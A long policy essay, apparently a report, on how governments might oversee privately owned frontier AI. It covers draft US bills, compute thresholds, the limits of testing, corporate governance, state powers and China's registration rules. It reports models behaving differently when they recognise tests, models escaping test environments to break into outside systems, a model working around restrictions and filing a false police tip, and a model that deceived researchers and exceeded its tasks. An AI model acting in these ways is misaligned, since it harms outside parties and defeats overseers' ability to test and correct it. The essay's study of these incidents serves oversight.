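The SAFE draft also goes beyond approving finished models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs adds in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that states could pass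 stronger protections of their own. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

#### Anthropic's second draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. These requirements match the June proposal, but the provisions that determine the consequences of a test had changed.

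Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under Anthropic's draft AI bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

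Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary power. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that when the White House made the company suspend foreign access to its models in June, it improvised with export-control law because no statute covered such a case. Involving a court is a sensible protection against that, but the FRONTIER Act also gives the developer a hearing and judicial review, after the order takes effect. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could stay in use during the court case, and if the developer published the weights in that time, the order would achieve little. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would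 address some of the other complaints.

### Why compute thresholds age

All these designs need a way to decide which models they cover. The usual one is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chips and running time, without anyone having to agree on what the model can do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act use the same figure.

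A computation threshold covers less over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. An ability that now takes ten times the threshold would fall below it in about 15 months. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and in that time the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 15.

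The rate is an average and may change, but the problem already exists. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic's June proposal relied on a compute threshold but didn't give a number. If Congress had adopted it with the familiar figure of 10²⁶, most of the company's models that year would have been exempt from the tests.

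The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Its summary mentions a power to raise the threshold by regulation, which would exempt more models, but no power to lower it. Lowering the threshold sixfold every year would keep it in line with the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. But the rule would then cover more and more models that pose no unusual danger, because inefficient training can use a lot of computation to little effect. The threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. A model can solve harder problems when given more time to work on them, with no change to its weights, and a developer can improve a small model by training it on a larger one's answers.

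The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers help a little, because a company that spends $10 billion on AI development stays in the highest tier however efficiently it trains each model. But the July version still applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. A newcomer that copies known methods cheaply would fall below both the spending and compute thresholds.

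A capability threshold measures dangerous abilities directly. The rule might apply once a model can, in tests, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without help, or guide a person with little training through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. The threshold doesn't become outdated as models get more efficient, because it also covers small models that have these abilities. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay asked for thresholds of this kind. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until somebody has tested it, and by then the model exists and may already be in use inside the company. Somebody must also keep the tests up to date.

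The two kinds of threshold work better together. Computation and spending can determine which developers have to run the tests, with a cutoff low enough to include efficient newcomers, and the results can determine what else those developers have to do. A company whose model turned out to be harmless would then only have to pay for a modest set of tests. Kaplan's evidence counts against using compute to judge how dangerous a model is, but not against measuring it, and he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

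### What a test can show

A capability test shows only the minimum a model can do. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, evaluators know it has that ability. They learn much less if it fails, because they may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a criminal with more patience might succeed.

Behavioural tests also have a statistical limit. If a model behaves properly in 300 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At a 1% rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would still fail 10,000 times daily. Demonstrating the aviation standard of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. These estimates hold only if the trials resemble ordinary use and the model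 behaves the same way in both.

There is good evidence against the last assumption. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. This matters because recognising a test can change how a model behaves.

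In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, after the training, the models also mentioned being tested more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that the more aware the models were of being tested, the fewer covert actions they took. The training probably helped, but a regulator who saw only the drop in o3's rate would overestimate how much.

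These are 2025 models, and more capable successors have probably become better at recognising artificial situations. Evaluators can build tests from real work or examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Realistic tests also create a danger, which became clear in the summer of 2026.

### Tests that reached the real world

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the model had reached "systems it was never supposed to touch".

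Other companies then reported cases of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other programmers could have downloaded it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

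Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) partly blames the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This is the reverse of the problem Needham and colleagues studied. A model may do real damage if it mistakes ordinary systems for a test, whereas the opposite mistake gives useful evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

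A second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers a wider range of behaviour. During evaluations and ordinary work inside Anthropic, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

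A rule that applies only at release would have prevented none of these incidents. The models were being tested or used inside their companies, and it made no difference whether they had already been released, as Haiku 4.5 had been in October 2025. Requiring approval before internal deployment would cover ordinary work inside a company, but it would miss most of the break-ins, which happened during the kind of testing that approval requires. A law that requires more cybersecurity tests under more realistic conditions will create more opportunities for break-ins unless it also regulates how evaluators run the tests. This applies to government evaluators too, since testers working for the British government reported a separate incident with a Claude model.

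The political response was quick but only partly aimed at this problem. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill from the same week in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government could use that power only if somebody noticed the danger, and the Philadelphia case went unreported for two months. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders in a letter (ARI, 2026) for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Representative Suhas Subramanyam's suggestion addressed the problem more directly. He wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer intends it to work (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment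 language to FRONTIER Act*).

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would probably have had to report the break-ins to the government, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. Officials could not have issued an emergency order without finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and nothing the companies have disclosed comes near that. A false tip to the police should not shut down a laboratory either. A developer can prevent a repeat far more easily by checking its network connections before a test and having someone monitor the test.

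That suggests a duty that is lighter than release approval and begins earlier. Before the first test of a dangerous ability, a developer or outside evaluator would show that the test environment has no route to the internet, or only a monitored one, and would afterwards report any escape within days. Wider internal use would require more evidence, and release would require still more. The FAA treats prototype aircraft in much the same way. A manufacturer can get an experimental certificate long before it has proved that the design is safe for passengers, but the certificate limits where the aircraft may fly and who may be on board.

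## What private ownership takes out of public hands

All the American proposals depend on a developer handing over test results, internal records or access to the model. The developer has these because it owns the model. Ownership also lets it decide when to train and release, control the weights, keep the profits and choose where to operate. A public authority could seek each of these powers separately, and some would be much easier to get than others.

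### Knowing what the model can do

The developer of a private AI system knows much more about it than outsiders do, which economists call information asymmetry. The developer can see which tests the model failed, how it was trained and the logs of what it did for staff, while outsiders see only the finished product and whatever the developer publishes about it. A regulator would need the raw test results, incident records and access to unreleased versions, including ones without the filters that customers get, because filters can hide what a model is able to do.

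Companies object that such records contain trade secrets, meaning valuable information that they keep from competitors. That is a good reason to limit who sees the records, but a poor one for keeping regulators out, since drug inspectors routinely read confidential manufacturing details. It may be harder to find officials who can interpret the material. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's mission to the United Nations, describes a gap in expertise between the companies and the public bodies that oversee them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

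Pay explains much of the gap. Most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Agencies can pay some specialists more, and some people will accept less money to work for the public, but experienced evaluators who do so give up a great deal of pay.

At present, investors have a stronger legal claim to information than the public does. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, securities law required it to describe the risks to buyers. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for saying little about the dangers to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus written for the public. A government could adopt the idea at little expense, though a company's lawyers would probably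 write the second document as defensively as the first.

Even with full access, a regulator would still be uncertain, because the developer is uncertain too. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it may not notice a sharp acceleration in its own rate of development until after it has happened.

### The decision to release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for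 safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a product it had been counting on, which is evidence that a company can restrain itself. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result.

OpenAI could have released the model anyway without approval from any American authority. California's 2025 transparency law would have let the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework, but the law would also have let the company avoid this by changing the framework and publishing its reasons. The federal government might have improvised an order, as it did against Anthropic in June, and customers could have cancelled their subscriptions. These responses would all have come after release, and only if someone outside the company learned what the tests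 had found. An employee might have reported the findings, and the California law protects some employees who do.

A company that cancels a release does not have to delete the weights or stop its own staff from using the model, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it has done either. When OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the public again relied mainly on the company's judgment that it was good enough. To rely less on that judgment, a regulator would need notice of the planned release, the test results and the power to delay.

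### Weights, computers and a discovery in cryptography

Cryptography keeps bank transfers and private messages secret by relying on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods.

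Secrecy is sensible here because publishing the methods would help attackers before banks and governments could switch to newer standards, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. But it also means outsiders have to take the assurance of no immediate threat largely on trust. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid, but only after the Americans had briefed it. Governments that Washington has not briefed must plan an expensive change on the word of two companies and a few agencies.

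The companies could have chosen differently. If they had published everything, no authority could have taken the methods back. The US government could have asked a court to stop them only if it had known beforehand, and American courts are very reluctant to ban publication in advance. If the companies had stayed silent, they would probably have broken no law, because American law has no general duty to report a weakness in mathematics that someone else designed. The public could not have objected to a decision it did not know about. The companies could even have looked for a buyer, since brokers already sell unpublished software flaws to governments.

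A duty to report such discoveries to a named authority would close part of that gap, but the choice of authority matters. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged sensitive American networks on 2 December to switch faster, but it also collects foreign intelligence, so it can benefit from weaknesses that other countries have not fixed. A duty to tell every government at once would make a leak very likely.

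A regulator that wanted to know what else these models can do would have to run them. If it took a copy of the weights, it could work independently, but it would need expensive computers, and thieves would have a second place to steal the weights from. If it tested on the developer's machines, the developer might see the test questions.

AI developers often use computers that belong to other companies. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom, a chip designer, and buys computing from Amazon and Google. A government could therefore ask several companies for records or help, but those companies also have money at stake. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes suppliers that lend to Anthropic and buy its shares on terms tied to chip deliveries and revenue.

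### The profits and the pressure to earn them

Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 2 November 2026 shows a frontier developer's finances unusually clearly. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and certain charitable charges.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
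|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 144% | About 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, about $5 billion of it according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. To get cheaper capacity, it has made long-term commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, that bring its total promised spending to about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are spread over many years and revenue is still growing fast, but the company has to keep growing to meet them. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million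 off revenue growth between the two quarters.

Anthropic could still afford to hold back a model. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover operating expenses at the third quarter's rate for two years with no revenue. But it would risk losing customers to a rival while it waited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to competitors unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own.

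The financing contracts add further pressure. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in notes that stand in for Anthropic's chip rent, and the interest on new notes rises from 9% to 13% during a contractual "Breach Period". Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, as securities rules allow for confidential terms that it considers immaterial to investors. A safety regulator would want those targets because they would show whether the company could lose its funding by delaying a release.

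The public normally gets its share of the profits through tax, which depends heavily on where a company books them. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund for charities and possibly for people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). At the valuation of $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected in October, that stake would be worth $75 billion. Anthropic chose the size and purpose of this large gift, whereas a legislature would normally decide the rate and use of a tax.

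### Choosing where to operate

A company can choose where to incorporate, open offices, build data centres and sell its products. This gives it leverage over governments that want the jobs or the product. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days.

Relocating is harder for an AI company than threatening to do so. Its engineers have families, its data centres need power connections that take years to arrange, and its largest customers would stay where they are. A regulator can make access to those customers conditional on following its rules, though this works well only if the market is large. A regulator can also bargain with a company to stay. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a commitment that it would remain in the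 state. He had that leverage because OpenAI had begun as a charity under his office's supervision. Only Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had a similar claim.

### Corporate forms meant to resist investors

Anthropic and OpenAI both foresaw that investors might push them to put profit ahead of safety, and adopted legal structures that should make this harder.

#### Anthropic's trust and its founders

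Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

This status mostly protects directors who choose to give up profit and does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even then, a court will uphold a decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue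 humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the company's filing as leaving it "wiggle room".

Delaware requires a report to shareholders on the public benefit every two years. Anthropic has promised one every year and makes it public. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". But the company chose the five goals in the report and assessed itself against them, with closing comments from its own trust.

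The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the more unusual part of the design. It holds a special share with no economic value that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees own no stock in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined them in July. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions, but that power is indirect. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they have to work through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

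The trust has not always used the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others on the board, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For about five months, therefore, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, although the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat. In August one of the trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company, though Cuéllar may have been entirely independent.

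The seven founders have their own special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that oversees nominations to the board. These arrangements protect the company well against impatient investors, but much less if the founders misjudge a model. The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, as Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

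#### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. Under a written agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. This arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a public official is party to the agreement and could go to court over it.

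Day to day, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee must intervene to block a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict of interest in the role where it matters most.

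In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could veto a decision on safety grounds. It does suggest that a board cannot easily use its formal powers when staff and investors both oppose it.

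The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether the committee can overrule management either, because OpenAI's management announced and defended the decision. A better test would be a release that the chief executive wanted and the committee refused, but no such case has become public at either company.

### Influence over the rules

Owners of frontier models also help write the rules that bind them. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000, according to federal disclosures reported by MIT Technology Review in January 2025. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta, a much older company with many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

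Spending on elections is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This split within the industry makes it unlikely that one company will simply buy the law it wants, but companies or their investors are still paying for much of the campaign on each side.

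Spending figures cannot show whether the lobbying worked, but documents that Time obtained in 2023 provide better evidence. They show that OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. The text that the European Parliament approved did not automatically classify them as high-risk. Other companies had asked for the same thing, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

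Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, and thirteen raised direct advocacy. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the gap in expertise between companies and officials. An official who needs to know what a model can do will usually have to ask the company that built it, and the company may propose a law in the same meeting. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 left the Commerce Department unable to set standards for evaluators, even though Anthropic had argued more publicly than any other developer for binding rules.

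The most direct remedy is for governments to pay for their own expertise. They could also publish the drafts that companies send to lawmakers, so that critics do not have to get them from a news outlet, as they did with Anthropic's.

### What private ownership brings

Defenders of private ownership can point first to the money it raises. In its final prospectus before pricing, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Its operating expenses in one quarter were nearly twice the US National Science Foundation's annual budget of about $9 billion. Few legislatures would have approved that much money for an uncertain technology, and none could have moved as fast. People who now use AI to find software flaws or design medicines benefit from risks that private investors took.

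Private ownership also spreads power. If one government ran the only frontier laboratory, its leaders could use the models against opponents, and citizens would have no alternative. Competing companies can check one another's claims and hire one another's dissatisfied staff. In the cryptography case, two of them reached similar findings separately, so neither could have kept them secret for long. But rivalry is also the main reason developers give for not slowing down, and power split among a handful of companies is still concentrated. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only these companies and their host governments can slow AI down.

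People injured by a private company's model can also sue the company and obtain its internal documents, while governments are often immune from such suits and can classify the evidence. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm is hard to trace or too large for the company to pay for.

Governments have also made bad decisions about secrets. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for more than five years before telling the company, The Washington Post reported in 2017. By then somebody had stolen the agency's attack tool. It later appeared online, and criminals or hostile states used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and computers around the world. Nationalising the laboratories would put decisions like the one in December 2026 in the hands of agencies with a similar temptation. A duty to report dangerous findings, with an outside body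 to check that somebody acts on them, would be useful whether a company or a state owned the model.

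## What powers states have over privately owned AI

A state can control a company without owning it. Private companies supply most American homes with electricity, for example, but public commissions set the prices they may charge. Governments have many such powers and could apply most of them to AI developers. The table lists eight, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Power | What it gives the state | A real use |
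|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Sight of tests, incidents or plans | In 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report large training runs and safety tests |
| Licensing | Power to stop an activity until the company meets set conditions | In 1987 US regulators shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after finding that operators slept on duty |
| Purchasing conditions | Power to direct the terms on which the state buys | In January 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts |
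| Export controls | Power to stop sales or access abroad | In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| Emergency production law | Power to direct a company to fill government orders first | In 2020 President Trump used one to make General Motors build ventilators |
| Veto share | Power to stop certain company decisions | In 2025 US officials reportedly used one to keep a US Steel plant in Illinois working |
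| Utility regulation | Power to direct prices and whom the company serves | In 1968 US regulators made AT&T let customers connect other firms' devices to its telephone network |
| Public ownership | Power to direct the whole business | In 2009 the US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors |

A disclosure duty lets officials see a danger but gives them no power to stop it. Biden's was also short-lived because he imposed it by executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Licensing gives regulators much more power because they can halt operations without taking ownership. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the privately owned Peach Bottom power station to shut down, and its reactors produced no electricity for about two years.

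Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want the contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is just over 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Export controls mostly do not restrict domestic use, though the June 2026 order against Anthropic also cut off American users as a side effect.

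The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other work. The Act is harder to apply to AI models than to ventilators, because its regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is such a product. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but then took other action instead, so the argument remains untested.

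A veto share, often called a golden share, lets a government block only the decisions on an agreed list. The US government got its share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. For an AI developer, the list could include publishing weights or moving abroad. Utility regulation would help customers who fear high prices or losing access, but it could make safety worse, because a utility normally has to serve everyone who pays and a developer needs to be able to refuse a customer who seems to be planning an attack.

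Public ownership can give a state less control in practice than a licence does. When the US Treasury owned shares in General Motors, it left the managers to run the company. It sold the last of those shares in 2013. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board.

### Limits in American law

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the authority to do so. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress opposes it. Under this precedent, a president who seized an AI laboratory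 without Congress's approval would probably lose in court, but Congress could pass a law authorising the seizure.

If the US government took over an AI company, it would have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Regulation is much cheaper because a rule that only lowers a company's value seldom counts as a taking. Courts consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. A three-month delay for safety tests would very likely not be a taking. If the government took a copy of a model's weights for its own use, the company would have a strong claim to payment.

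Trade secrets are property too, but a company can give up some protection in return for permission to sell. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on safety data that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if the law had warned beforehand that officials might disclose it, because Monsanto had accepted those terms by applying. An AI law could therefore require test results as a condition of release, as long as it states in advance who will see them.

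The Court limited this reasoning in 2015, when the government relied on the Monsanto case to defend a scheme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crops. The Court replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". Developers and regulators would presumably argue about whether a frontier model is dangerous enough for the Monsanto reasoning to apply.

Free speech is the least settled of these limits. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that encryption source code was speech, and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before posting it online. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. In 2001 an appeals court in New York also treated code as speech, but it allowed the government to regulate what the code does when it runs. The case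 for treating model weights as speech is weaker, because nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code.

Courts are also unsure whether what models write counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A law governing which political opinions a chatbot may express would still face a serious legal challenge. Requiring a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is much safer legally, because it concerns a physical danger rather than a viewpoint.

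### China's registration system

Most of China's leading AI developers are private too, and they must register before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules date from August 2023 and cover services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. The developer assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it. It then sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with details of its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can test the model and ask for changes before the CAC adds the service to its public list.

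ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* finds that two leading experts have reached essentially opposite conclusions about whether China's filing requirement for AI services amounts to licensing. One of them, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, notes that lawyers have seen many firms merely register their assessments with a local office. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the Cyberspace Administration of China may take down services that have not filed, and that app stores must check compliance before listing them. Even if officials rarely refuse a registration, a company that cannot safely operate without one is close to needing a licence.

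Regulators seem to approve many services. MLex, a regulatory news service, gives a national total of 748 generative AI services at the end of 2025. The regulator added 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 more in March and April, bringing the total to 868. The lists do not show how many developers failed or had to change their models before approval.

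The assessment mainly covers content. It is based on a safety standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that is aimed primarily at services that can influence opinion. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It calls for developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions. In manual testing, reviewers draw at least 1,000 of these, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Developers also filter illegal material out of the training data at several stages. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that the industry calls this "safe in, safe out", in the hope that a model will not produce material it was not trained on.

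Those 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into computers, help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also do not cover internal deployment, because they exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Zhang (2024) argues that these measures protect the Chinese public very little and mostly assure the industry that the state supports its growth. This is a fair description of how the 2023 rules treat frontier risks, but it seems too harsh about content controls, since the founder of one companion chatbot, Alien Chat, is being criminally prosecuted for pornographic material the chatbot generated.

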